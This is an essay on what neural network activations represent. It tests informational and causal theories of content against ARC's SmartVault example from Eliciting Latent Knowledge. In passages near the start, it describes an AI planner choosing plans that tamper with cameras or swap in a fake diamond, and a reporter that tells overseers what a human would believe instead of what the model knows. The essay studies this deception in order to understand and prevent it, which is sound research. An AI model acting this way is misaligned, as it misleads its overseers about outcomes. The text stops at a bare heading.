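# What a neural network's internal variables represent: informational, causal and function-based theories of content

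## What does it mean for an activation to be about a diamond?

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using coefficients, called weights, and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, while the activations, the numbers the network computes internally, change from one input to the next. Researchers often describe a pattern of activations as being about something, such as a cat, the Golden Gate Bridge, or a black tile on a certain square of a game board. The philosophical question is what makes such a description true. This also matters in practice, because people who want to use the activations to check what an AI system has worked out about the world need to know what those activations represent.

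Machine learning has no settled answer, partly because engineers have seldom needed one. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that engineers use "representation" for any internal encoding that a model can use, whereas philosophers of mind usually require more than a correlation between an inner state and something outside. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) come from philosophy, neuroscience and computer science and do not all agree on a definition. In *Use and usability*, they use the neutral phrase "internal state" for anything that may or may not be a representation.

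### The SmartVault

AI safety researchers most often illustrate this problem with a diamond in a vault. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that an AI operates to protect a diamond from thieves. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators. The AI has a predictor, a network that uses the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to forecast the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. A planner then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage the second model rates highest.

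The predictor learns from recordings by gradient descent. For each recording, the training procedure measures the difference between the predicted and recorded frames, called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeated over enough recordings, this can produce a very good forecaster. But the loss depends only on the frames, so training uses no labels for whether the diamond was in the room.

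A person can follow a simple plan step by step, but a powerful search may find plans that are far too complicated for that. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after the real one is gone. The predicted footage would accurately forecast what the camera will show, and the planner would choose the plan because that footage looks good. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible but do not want to rely on it, since a sophisticated enough plan could tamper with those too.

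Robots already choose their movements in roughly this way. In *WB-RSI*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid robot a video model that predicts camera frames for each of a small set of candidate movements. A scorer uses these frames to estimate how much progress each movement would make, such as how high an object would rise, and the robot carries out the movement with the highest score. The whole system succeeded in 90% of attempts on average across five physical tasks. A plan that only looks good is unlikely to go unnoticed here, because the robot's sensors check the outcome afterwards and anyone can see whether a box has reached a table. But the robot still chooses its movements by how the future would look to a camera.

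### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues start from the intuition that if the predictor can forecast what the camera will show after elaborate tampering, then in some sense it "knows" about the tampering. They picture the predictor as first working out what is happening and then producing a video. To question it, they attach a second output part, the reporter, which shares the first stage and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to a viewer, in the hope that it will also answer truthfully in cases that no viewer could judge.

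To find out how this might fail, they suppose that the predictor and the human viewer each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a set of variables, or nodes, joined by arrows that show which variables depend on which. Given the values of some nodes, one can calculate probabilities for the others. They don't think a real network is this simple, but they argue that a reliable training method should at least work in this case.

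In the human's net, one node records where the diamond is, with values such as "Inside the SmartVault", "Inside a robber's pack" and "Out of the country". The predictor may instead have a node for every position (x, y, z), whose value is whatever is at that position. Translating this into the human's net is straightforward. The reporter searches the positions for the diamond, checks which of the human's options those coordinates fall under, and sets the human's node to that option. A reporter that fills in all the human's nodes this way is the direct translator. If the diamond is in the robber's pack, the direct translator reports this, even when the video suggests the diamond is safe.

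A different reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, would ignore nearly everything in the predictor. It would use only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part to work out what a person who had seen all this would believe. If a fake were good enough, this reporter would answer that the diamond is safe.

A human viewer gets the easy training cases right, so the two reporters give the same answers on them and have the same loss. If the labelers make mistakes, the human simulator has lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes. Christiano and colleagues consider several penalties that might make training favor the direct translator, and conclude that none works in the worst case.

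The problem remains open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the same two terms. Also in 2026, researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog listed eliciting latent knowledge among the alignment tasks that people find hard to supervise.

*ForeSay* (2026) builds something similar to the reporter but more limited. It adds a two-layer network that converts the internal features of a robot's predictor into the format of SigLIP, a model that places images and sentences in a common space. A planner can then compare a predicted outcome with a sentence. In live runs, planning with sentences achieved a safe placement rate of 84.1%. However, the added network was trained on demonstration frames to match SigLIP's encodings of images. It was therefore trained to convey only how a scene would look, and a perfect fake would presumably match the same sentence as the real object.

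### Why the machine's variables need a content

*ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement from the Alignment Research Center, described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Christiano and colleagues compare the direct translator to a dictionary. To determine whether there is a diamond in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th node equals its 187th. They add that such an entry is right only if those nodes "actually represent" what the translator takes them to represent.

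This condition is easy to miss in the example of the (x, y, z) positions because Christiano and colleagues wrote the labels themselves, stipulating that each node holds what is at a place. A trained network comes without labels. Suppose the values of these nodes were instead about how each place will look on camera. The same procedure, run over the same coordinates, would then place the diamond inside the vault whenever the fake was convincing. The reporter would still be translating faithfully, because the state it translated was about images. So whether a reporter is a direct translator depends on what the predictor's variables are about, and we can't call its answers honest or dishonest until we settle that.

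Defining "diamond" more precisely does not help much. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, starts from the seemingly precise definition of diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. It then considers an idealised agent that weighs a huge range of computer programs by how well they predict the input from its webcam. A program's output has a clear meaning because it has to match the webcam's stream of bits, but no general rule leads from the program's internal workings to an amount of diamond, even if those workings include an atom-by-atom model of the world. The designer cannot avoid this problem by asking for pictures of diamonds, because the agent could satisfy that request by taking control of the webcam.

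Christiano and colleagues more or less take the position that a theory of content can wait, since people recognise knowledge when they see it. They offer informal criteria and no definition. One criterion is that some feature of the AI's computation correlates robustly with the fact in question, and that this correlation helps to explain the low loss. Clear cases are enough for their purpose, which is to show that particular training methods fail. It is harder to see how clear cases could be enough to certify a method that works, because someone would then have to say what the honest answer is for a network whose variables nobody has labelled. A variable that correlates robustly with the diamond will also usually correlate with the diamond's image.

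The task resembles a philosophical problem that David Lewis stated in 1974, which Chalmers (2025) recalls in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*: given all the facts about a man called Karl as a physical system, work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. For a neural network, the given facts are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings. Researchers can have nearly all the facts about the network itself, which nobody has for a human brain, but they lack a rule for working out what the network represents from the given facts.

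### Content, error and two questions

A representation's content is what it is about, and its vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries that content. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) urges interpretability researchers to keep the two apart. In the vault example, the vehicle is a pattern of activation, which one could print as a list of numbers. The content is a condition that the world may or may not meet, such as a diamond being in the room. The popular term "feature" blurs this distinction because researchers use it for both a direction in activation space and a property of the input.

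The content of a representation determines when it is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a belief that today is sunny, which is true on sunny days and false on others. If its content were that today is hot, it might be false on a sunny day. A state misrepresents when its content does not match the world, and many philosophers hold that nothing is a representation unless it can misrepresent. The encyclopedia's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* distinguishes the kind of meaning that a theory of thought has to explain from natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire or a child's spots mean measles. Smoke and spots cannot be false, because they have these natural meanings only if there is a fire or a case of measles. The sentence "Colleen currently has measles" can be false, and so can a thought. An activation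 in the predictor might have meaning in the way smoke does or in the way the sentence does, and only in the second case could the predictor be mistaken about the diamond.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two questions that are easy to confuse. The representational status question is what makes a state a representation rather than mere internal activity. The content-determination question is why a representation has one content rather than another. Answering one can leave the other open. For example, on the most permissive usage that Baker and colleagues describe, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. Almost any state then counts as a representation, but the content question remains open because one state carries information about many things.

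Landau and Keren illustrate the content question with someone looking at a dog. Light reflects off the dog, forms an image on the retina and sets off a pattern of activity in the brain, and it is unclear why that pattern should be about the dog instead of the reflected light or the retinal image. The same question arises for a camera in a vault. Light from the diamond reaches a sensor, the sensor writes a frame, and the frame goes into the network. An activation that depends on the frame also depends on everything before it, so it could be about the diamond, the light, the sensor's response or the frame.

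### A toy vault

We can state the problem exactly with three yes-or-no variables. Let D be yes when the diamond is present, T when someone has placed a fake picture before the camera, and C when the camera shows a diamond. C is yes exactly when D or T is yes, so C = D ∨ T. Suppose that a predictor contains an activation that is on exactly when C is yes. The table scores this activation under two hypotheses about its content, counting "off" as a denial of that content.

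| D: diamond present | T: fake picture | C: camera shows a diamond | Activation | If its content is D | If its content is C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | on | correct | correct |
| yes | yes | yes | on | correct | correct |
| no | yes | yes | on | mistaken | correct |
| no | no | no | off | correct | correct |

The network's numbers and its forecast are the same under either hypothesis. D and C differ only in the third row, where the diamond is gone and the owner most needs to know. If no training example includes a fake picture, D and C agree throughout the training data. Another candidate, "there is a diamond or a fake picture in the room", describes the room and doesn't mention the camera's image, but it matches C in all four rows, so no observation within the toy vault could distinguish them.

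The toy example leaves out a lot. Its camera never misses a real diamond, and T stands for many ways ordinary-looking footage can arise. Christiano and colleagues mention footage that never came from the camera, failing photodetectors, and a camera pointed at a moving picture.

Chalmers names five families of theory about what determines a state's content, and thinks that nobody has a theory that is close to complete. Three of the families bear on the vault. On a covariation theory, which Chalmers calls informational, a state represents what it is statistically correlated with. On a causal theory, a state represents what causes it, or would cause it, under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in its discussion of the philosopher Dennis Stampe: a photograph is of Judy and not of her identical twin because Judy had the right causal part in producing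 it. On a teleosemantic theory, content depends on functions, usually ones that the state, or the systems that produce and use it, acquired through selection or learning.

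## Is it enough that an activation varies with the diamond?

A covariation theory would suit people who study neural networks, because they can measure correlations. They could run the predictor on thousands of recordings and compare the activation on each one with a record of what was in the vault. But any activation correlates with many things, so the theory needs a rule for choosing one of them as the content.

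### Indication

In his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a strict definition of carrying information. Artiga and Sebastián summarise it in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*. A state R carries the information that S if and only if P(S | R) = 1 given certain background conditions, while P(S) is less than 1 given those conditions alone. So R makes S certain when the background conditions alone do not.

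If the background conditions in the toy vault rule out fake pictures, an activation that is on exactly when the camera shows a diamond makes it certain that a diamond is present. It therefore carries the information that D, as well as the information that C. If fake pictures are possible, and D and T are independent and each have probability 1/2, the activation is on in three of the four equally likely cases, and the diamond is present in two of those three. P(D | on) then falls to 2/3, while P(C | on) is still 1.

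Dretske's original analysis also referred to background knowledge. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, knowledge already has content, so he had to modify the analysis to use it to explain content. In the modified version, an event of type R indicates that a state of affairs obtains if and only if it does obtain and its probability given R is one, assuming certain "channel conditions" hold. So an event can never indicate something false, and the same is true of the natural meaning of smoke.

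To make room for error, Dretske tied content to a learning period. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) describe his view in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a state represents whatever it carries information about at the end of learning, and later occurrences of the same state can be false. This seems to suit neural networks, which usually have a separate training phase. But if the training recordings include no fakes, the activation makes both D and C certain throughout training, and we still have to choose between them. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, note that Dretske also required the content to be, roughly, the logically strongest proposition that the state makes certain. This favors "there is a diamond" over "there is a diamond or a fake picture". However, the activation also makes it certain that there is a diamond *and* the camera shows one, which is at least as strong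 as either claim alone, so the rule does not separate the diamond from its image.

The requirement of certainty is also a problem because, as Artiga and Sebastián observe, one state in nature hardly ever makes another certain, even under favorable conditions. For example, cameras have noise and lights fail.

### Theories that use mutual information

Later theories drop the requirement of certainty and compare degrees of statistical dependence. The usual measure is mutual information, which tells us how much learning one variable reduces our uncertainty about another. Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, in bits:

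H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. If H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once we know Y, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

It is the same in both directions, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent.

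*A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (Usher, 2001) proposes that a concept represents the class of objects most likely to have caused it, as measured by mutual information, rather than whatever caused it on a particular occasion. A fat cat in poor light can therefore trigger a state that is about dogs, and the state is then false. Artiga and Sebastián break the proposal into two conditions. For an internal state R to represent S, S must make R more probable than anything else in the world does, and R must make S more probable than any other internal state does. The second condition explains why a state that responds to all mammals does not represent dogs, even if dogs trigger it best, because a state specific to dogs is better evidence of a dog.

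Chris Eliasmith gave a similar account in his 2000 dissertation. He held that a neural state's content is the causally related set of events with the highest statistical dependence on that state, taken over all stimulus conditions. Artiga and Sebastián grant that theories like these may capture how neuroscientists work. An experimenter shows an animal many stimuli and labels a neuron by the stimulus it responds to most strongly.

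As Roche and Sober explain, Usher's measure applies to a single pair of events and equals log₂ [P(S | R) / P(S)], while the standard mutual information defined above averages such terms over all the values the two variables can take. The figures below use the standard average.

### The toy vault in bits

Suppose one activation, a diamond-tracker, is on exactly when the diamond is present (D), and another, an image-tracker, is on exactly when the camera shows a diamond (C). If the diamond is present half the time and fake pictures appear independently of it, the number of bits each activation shares with D and C depends on how common fakes are.

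| How often a fake is present | Activation | Bits shared with D | Bits shared with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | diamond-tracker | 1 | 1 |
| never | image-tracker | 1 | 1 |
| 1% of the time | diamond-tracker | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1% of the time | image-tracker | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| half the time | diamond-tracker | 1 | 0.31 |
| half the time | image-tracker | 0.31 | 0.81 |

In the last case, C is yes in three of four equally likely outcomes, so H(C) = 0.81 bits. If we learn that the diamond is present, C must be yes, which leaves 0 bits of uncertainty. If we learn that it is absent, C depends on the fake, which leaves 1 bit. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, so I(D; C) = 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

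If the recordings contain no fakes, we can't tell the two activations apart, however many recordings we have. If fakes are rare, the activations differ by only 0.04 bits. The difference is large only when fakes are common, which nobody would expect in ordinary footage of a vault. Eliasmith's phrase "all stimulus conditions" would presumably include fakes, but we would still have to decide how often they occur, and we can't work that out from the network.

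Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection using the dronefly, a harmless insect that predators avoid because it resembles a honeybee. Suppose bees and droneflies each trigger a predator's alarm state with probability 0.6, and 60% of these insects are droneflies. Most alarms are false, but the state still seems to be about bees or something dangerous, because otherwise we could not explain why the predator refuses an easy meal. Usher's first condition rules this out, since bees are no more likely than droneflies to trigger the state. If bees evolved to look slightly less like typical bees, droneflies would be more likely to trigger it. Artiga and Sebastián add that if contents depend on how common things are, killing some bees could change what a predator's state is about. Similarly, a series of thefts with fake pictures could change what the predictor's activation is about without changing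 any of its weights.

One could accept this and say that the predator represents droneflies, or bee-looking things. Artiga and Sebastián think "bee-looking things" is a somewhat plausible answer for simple animals but not for people. People can plainly think about bees, and could even if most of the insects they called bees were droneflies.

### Why the sensor reading always does at least as well

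A network that received only the current frame could not contain the diamond-tracker in the last case of the table, because when C is yes, nothing in the frame distinguishes a diamond from a fake. Processing a signal cannot add information about its source, a general principle called the data-processing inequality.

Let A be an activation that depends on the diamond only through the sensor reading C. We can split the information that A shares with C and D together in two ways:

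I(A; C, D) = I(A; C) + I(A; D | C)

I(A; C, D) = I(A; D) + I(A; C | D)

The term I(A; D | C) is what A tells us about the diamond once we already know the sensor reading. It is zero, because the reading was A's only source of news about the diamond. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(A; C) = I(A; D) + I(A; C | D) ≥ I(A; D)

since mutual information is never negative. The image-tracker in the last case illustrates this, with 0.81 = 0.31 + 0.50.

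This holds only if C includes everything the network receives. The SmartVault's predictor also takes in earlier frames and the planned actions. If an earlier frame showed a thief setting up the fake, an activation could share more information with the diamond than with the current frame. But if S is the whole record of frames and actions, the inequality applies again, and A shares at least as much information with S as with D. Even an activation that tracks the diamond perfectly shares 1 bit with each. So a rule that picks whatever shares the most information with a state can never select the diamond over the full sensory record.

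Roche and Sober prove a similar result for Usher's measure. Suppose a dog causes a state of the retina, which in turn causes a belief state. Each cause raises the probability of its effects, and once we know the state of the retina, learning that there is a dog does not change the probability of the belief state. The retinal state then makes the belief state more probable than the dog does, so on Usher's measure the belief would be about the retina. In the toy vault, the diamond and its image tie on this measure because P(on | D) and P(on | C) are both 1. If the camera sometimes missed a real diamond, P(on | D) would drop below 1 and the image would score higher.

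Roche and Sober then checked eight basic theories that use only probabilities and causes, along with 240 combinations of them. None could both pick out the distant object instead of a nearer cause and avoid contents joined by "or". Philosophers call these two requirements the distality and disjunction problems. The only basic theory that can pick out the distant object takes the content to be whatever is most probable given the state. But "a diamond or a fake picture" is more probable than "a diamond" whenever the state sometimes occurs with only a fake, so this theory gives the "or" content. Pearson correlation and standard mutual information did not help either. Roche and Sober did find that one measure, which compares squared probabilities, meets both requirements. They call it "rather strange-looking" and show that it fails a slightly stricter version of the disjunction test, but they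 still think the search is worth continuing.

*Greatest surprise reduction semantics* (Weissglass 2020) proposes another causal theory that uses information theory to solve the problems of misrepresentation and disjunction. In information theory, the surprise of an event is −log₂ of its probability. If the theory measures how much a state lowers this number, its measure is the same as Usher's, and Roche and Sober's proof would seem to apply to it.

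Eliasmith tried to rule out the nearer causes by excluding any candidate that an internal computation connects to the state. That might exclude the frame, since the network computes the activation from it. Artiga and Sebastián reply that candidates outside the system remain, such as a face-looking thing instead of a face. In the toy vault, "there is a diamond or a fake picture in the room" is such a candidate, and it shares the same 0.81 bits with the image-tracker as C does. Artiga and Sebastián also object that the rule excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other brain states.

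They suggest that a state can have the function of representing something distant even though it correlates better with something near. But if function fixes the distance, they add, it is no longer obvious what information adds to the theory. Usher, in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues instead that performance at sorting things into categories, together with statistical relations, explains misrepresentation without appealing to functions. He also thinks this is closer to what neuroscientists do. That may be so, but a predictor's sorting performance could separate the diamond from its image only if the scenes it sorted included fakes and someone supplied the right answers.

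### Does looking forward change the order?

So far the activation has come after the sensor reading. A forecast comes before the frame it forecasts, and this reverses the inequality. Let F be the forecast, W the complete state of the world at the future moment (including the lighting, the camera and anything in front of it), and V the frame that the camera then records. The frame depends on W and perhaps some random noise, so once we know W, the forecast tells us nothing more about V. The same derivation with new letters gives

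I(F; W) ≥ I(F; V)

A forecast therefore shares at least as much information with the future state of the world as with the future image, even if the network was trained only on images. On a covariation theory, this might seem enough for the forecast to represent the future state of the world.

Unfortunately, the result is about the complete state W, not the presence of the diamond, D. D is only one part of W, and knowing it doesn't settle what the frame will show, because a fake could be there too. In the toy vault, W is the pair (D, T). With fair coins, a perfect forecast of C shares 0.81 bits with each of W and C, but only 0.31 with D. A forecast that tracked the future diamond perfectly would share 1 bit with D and 0.31 with C, so a forecast can share more information with the diamond than with its image. But this example assumes that the network already forecasts the diamond separately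 from its image, and whether it does is what we wanted to find out.

Adding detail to a variable can never reduce the information it shares with something else, so W, the most complete description, always shares at least as much information with an internal state as any other description does. If a state represented whatever it shared most information with, every forecast could have the whole future state of the world as its content, and no forecast would be about the diamond in particular.

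### The computer's case and the rock

The problems so far concern which content a state has, but mutual information also has trouble explaining why some things count as knowledge or representation at all. In *The accumulation of knowledge*, a series of essays on the AI Alignment Forum, Flint (2021) asks what it would mean, in purely physical terms, for knowledge to build up in one region of a closed system. One candidate is mutual information between the region and the rest of the system, which we would measure by setting up the system many times with different starting conditions and comparing the configurations.

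Flint imagines a shipping container that holds a computer with a camera, programmed to find an object and store its location. As the computer scans the container, the mutual information between its memory and the object's position goes up, as it should. But light from the object also reaches every other surface in its line of sight. Each photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond where it lands, so over time the computer's metal case also comes to have high mutual information with the object's position. It seems wrong to say that the case knows where the object is.

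Another counterexample is a computer that uses an electron microscope to draw a circuit diagram of its own processor. The computer is surely learning something. But the mutual information between any variable and itself is its entropy, so by this measure the computer already has complete information about itself before it starts, just as a rock does. Flint concludes that information is necessary for knowledge but not sufficient, because the measure doesn't reflect whether the information is useful and accessible.

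Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, questioned the example of the case by comparing it to a one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random key. Suppose C = A ⊕ B, which is yes when exactly one of A and B is yes. If B is set by a fair coin flip independent of A, we can learn nothing about A from C alone, although anyone who also knew B could work out A. Similarly, the marks on the case depend on the object's position but also on many other unknown influences, and once we allow for our uncertainty about those, the marks may share little information with the position. Another reader added that the information in the case depends on extremely fine differences, whereas a rough measurement of the computer's memory would still be enough to recover the location.

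I think these replies weaken the example without removing the problem behind it. They show that the amount of information depends on which other factors we treat as known, much as the figures for the toy vault depend on how common fakes are. But some objects, such as an exposed photographic film that nobody develops, carry robust information and still know nothing. Noise and coarse measurement don't help with the rock either, because a variable's mutual information with itself equals its full entropy however we describe it. A better reply is to split the computer into parts and measure how much information its memory carries about its processor.

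In a neural network whose later layers receive information only through earlier ones, the data-processing inequality implies that no layer carries more information about the diamond than the raw input. If the amount of information were all that mattered, no layer would represent the diamond better than the raw frames. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the information condition, since a separate classifier can often read facts about the world off their activations. This is good evidence of mutual information, but a file storing the camera's footage would also meet the condition, and they go on to consider four more. Even *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, which argues that standard information theory already contains an adequate notion of content, describes that content as natural meaning.

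### Do models that agree represent the same thing?

Some researchers have looked for evidence of what networks represent by comparing them with each other. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their activations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network takes in images and the other text. If so, the shared structure would seem to be about the world rather than about pixels or words.

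To test for convergence, researchers give two models matching inputs, such as pictures and their captions. For each model, they calculate how similar its activations are for every pair of inputs, then compare the two resulting tables of similarities. Landau and Keren object that such a comparison shows only that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, not why a state has one content rather than another or which of its occurrences are errors.

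The toy vault gives a precise example of their objection. In recordings without fakes, an activation that tracks the diamond and one that tracks its image have identical similarity tables, so any such comparison would give them a perfect score even though they track different things. Two activations that both track the image also match perfectly when tested on all four kinds of room, yet both are on when the diamond is gone but still appears in the image.

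Landau and Keren also draw on Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026). *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that some of the reported convergence was an artefact of measurement. Landau and Keren describe this as a proof that larger models have more chance correlations between activations and the properties under study, but the proof is about similarity scores between two models. For measures that compare the whole tables, such as centered kernel alignment, the expected score between unrelated activations grows with the number of activations relative to the number of test inputs. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which raises the score further for deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Measures of shared neighbors are much less prone to these problems. If we take each input's 10 nearest neighbors among 1,024 inputs, two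 unrelated models will share about 1% of them by chance, however wide the models are.

To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recalculated the best match each time, and rescaled the real score so that zero meant it was no better than a high score among the shuffled ones. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between centered kernel alignment and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall arrangement of inputs.

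Other researchers have since disputed both halves of that conclusion. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that agreement about neighbors collapses on larger sets of pictures unless the number of neighbors grows in proportion, and they argue that the models share only coarse structure. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute this collapse at least partly to a change of scale, because the 10 nearest neighbors lie closer together in a larger set. They also show that correcting a maximum over layers can remove a trend. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed a trend from 0.68 to −0.85, but the corrected trend kept its original sign at fixed middle and final layers. Shi and colleagues therefore consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

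If the models do converge, in detail and across the whole arrangement, that would be some evidence against the idea that the shared structure is about pixels, because a language model trained only on text has never received any. Landau and Keren allow a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which models approach a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations. But the way people photograph and describe things is part of what generates a picture and its caption. If someone photographs a convincing fake and writes "a diamond on a pedestal" underneath, the picture and caption will match even though the vault may be empty.

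## Can causes and counterfactuals separate the diamond from its image?

Correlation is the same in both directions, but causes come before their effects. A diamond reflects light into the camera, the camera produces an image, and the image turns the activation on. Causal theories of content try to use this order. Causes also pick out individuals, as in the example of Judy's photograph. The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984), thought some causal theory was the best hope for explaining content, although most of his paper is about how hard it is for such a theory to allow for mistakes.

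### The crude causal theory and the disjunction problem

On the crude causal theory, the simplest version, a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F is always what causes the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Joan, who has a belief state that cats usually cause. One day a small fox causes it. Cats are then not the only cause of the state, so its content can't be "there is a cat". It has to be something like "there is a cat or a small fox", which makes Joan right, although we would like to say that she mistook a fox for a cat. Any other mistake would widen the content in the same way, so the state could never be wrong. This is called the disjunction problem. In the vault, the first fake picture to turn the activation on would change the activation's content from "diamond" to "diamond or fake picture".

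Robert Cummins argues in *Covariance II*, a chapter on Fodor's theory, that even foxes can count as a reliable cause of Joan's state, because any causal route is reliable if we describe the circumstances in enough detail. Some mistakes are also systematic, as when a person takes every shrew for a mouse. Most networks make systematic mistakes too, because they compute the same activations whenever they receive the same frames, so a fake that works once will work every time.

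The problem can arise even when nobody makes a mistake. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make someone think of dogs. A causal theory has to explain why that thought is about dogs and not about the question that prompted it.

### Where along the chain?

Even if only real diamonds ever started the process, the light, the sensor's readings and the pixel values would also be causes of the activation. The distality problem is the difficulty of explaining why the activation should represent the diamond, at the far end of the chain, rather than the light or the pixels. The problem arises for every sense. When someone hears a dog, the causes of their thought include the dog, the sound, the vibration of the eardrum and the movement of a small bone in the ear.

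The disjunction problem concerns different causes on different occasions, whereas the distality problem concerns several causes on the same occasion. A theory could solve the distality problem by treating the pixels as what the activation represents. The disjunction problem would then largely disappear for the vault, because a fake picture and a diamond produce the same kind of image. But the activation would also be correct whenever a fake was in place, so the owner couldn't use it to tell whether the diamond was there.

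### Dretske's learning period

During Dretske's learning period, a teacher makes sure that only the right causes produce the symbol. Fodor objects that there is no moment when learning a symbol ends and ordinary use begins. This boundary can be unclear even for a network, because developers often train a finished model further. Fodor also points out that the proposal covers only learned states, so innate information could never be false.

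His main objection concerns what would have happened if training had gone differently. A learner might see only real examples during training and respond correctly to all of them, but later respond the same way to a lookalike. If the lookalike had appeared just before training ended, it would have set off the response then too. So the learner's response was to "the real thing or the lookalike" all along. Dretske could hardly dismiss this as hypothetical, because he reasoned the same way about a planet that has both water and a different liquid that passes for it. He held that someone who had met only one of the liquids would have a concept that covered both.

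Dretske might answer that the teacher would have corrected the response to the lookalike. Fodor rejects this because content would then depend on the teacher's intentions, which already have content. The answer looks more promising for the predictor, because the loss determines each correction by arithmetic, whatever anyone intends at that moment. But the loss depends only on the frames, so if a recording had included a perfect fake, training would not have turned the activation off. The corrections therefore favor the view that the activation represents the image rather than the diamond.

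### Normal and ideal conditions

Another repair counts only the causes that operate under normal or ideal conditions. Dennis Stampe illustrated this with tree rings. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so its rings represent its age. If insects produced an extra ring, that ring would misrepresent the tree's age. For the vault, normal conditions might include good light, a working camera and no fake pictures.

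Fodor doubts that we can separate causes from background conditions in this way unless the thing has a purpose. A thermometer's purpose is to measure air temperature, so we count the vacuum in its tube as a background condition. But the diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and their body temperature, and nothing about the coin makes one of these what it represents and the other a background condition. The repair therefore seems to need a notion of function, which is central to teleosemantic theories.

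Even if we had a list of normal conditions, it would not solve the distality problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, images of dogs cause thoughts of dogs under normal conditions just as dogs do. It is also unclear why the state should keep its content when conditions are abnormal. Even if the activation would have been about a diamond had there been no fake, we can't infer from this what it is about when there is a fake.

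The conditions may also be circular. A cat is sure to produce a thought of a cat only if the person pays attention and draws the right conclusions from what they know, all of which involves representation. Fodor later replied that a theory requires only that some mechanism connect cats with the thought, and need not describe how it works. Cummins compares this to defining caloric, a hypothetical fluid once thought to make things hot, as whatever increases in a pan of water on a lit stove, without explaining what caloric is.

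### Rupert's best test

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposes that a mental term refers to the natural kind that is most efficient at causing it. A natural kind is a category that scientists find useful, such as gold or horses. Its efficiency is measured by its success rate for the term, which is the share of the occasions on which its members caused a person to use any mental term that they caused this one. If horses have caused a person to use mental terms on 100 occasions, and "horse" was among the terms on 45 of them, the success rate is 0.45.

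This differs from asking what share of "horse" thoughts horses cause. Rupert suggests that horses might cause only 5% of his "horse" thoughts, since conversation and reasoning cause most of the others, but that horses might still have a success rate above 99%. A cow on a dark night may occasionally cause a "horse" thought, but cows nearly always cause other thoughts, so their success rate is low and the thought is a mistake. The theory can therefore explain ordinary errors.

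Comparing rates has more trouble with a perfect fake. In the toy vault, diamonds and fake pictures both turn the activation on every time, so both have a rate of 1. Combining two kinds usually lowers the rate. If dogs cause a state 95% of the time and foxes cause it 5% of the time, the rate for equal numbers of dogs and foxes together is only 50%. But the rate for "diamonds or fake pictures" is still 1, the same as for diamonds alone.

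Rupert excludes such mixtures by allowing only natural kinds as candidates. This presumably rules out pictures of diamonds too, which the theory needs to do because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, dogs can't have a higher success rate than their sensory effects, much as the diamond could not score higher than its image on Usher's measure. But some fakes do belong to natural kinds, such as cubic zirconia, a crystal that jewellers use to imitate diamond. If it turned the activation on about as often as diamond does, Rupert's rule for near-ties would make the activation refer to both.

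Rupert defends the restriction by arguing that the natural sciences supply the list of things a mental state could refer to, and that psychology explains people better if their mental terms refer to natural kinds. The second argument may not apply to a predictor. He also intends the restriction for basic terms, such as an infant's concept of an object, so applying it to activations extends it beyond the cases he intended.

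### Asymmetric dependence

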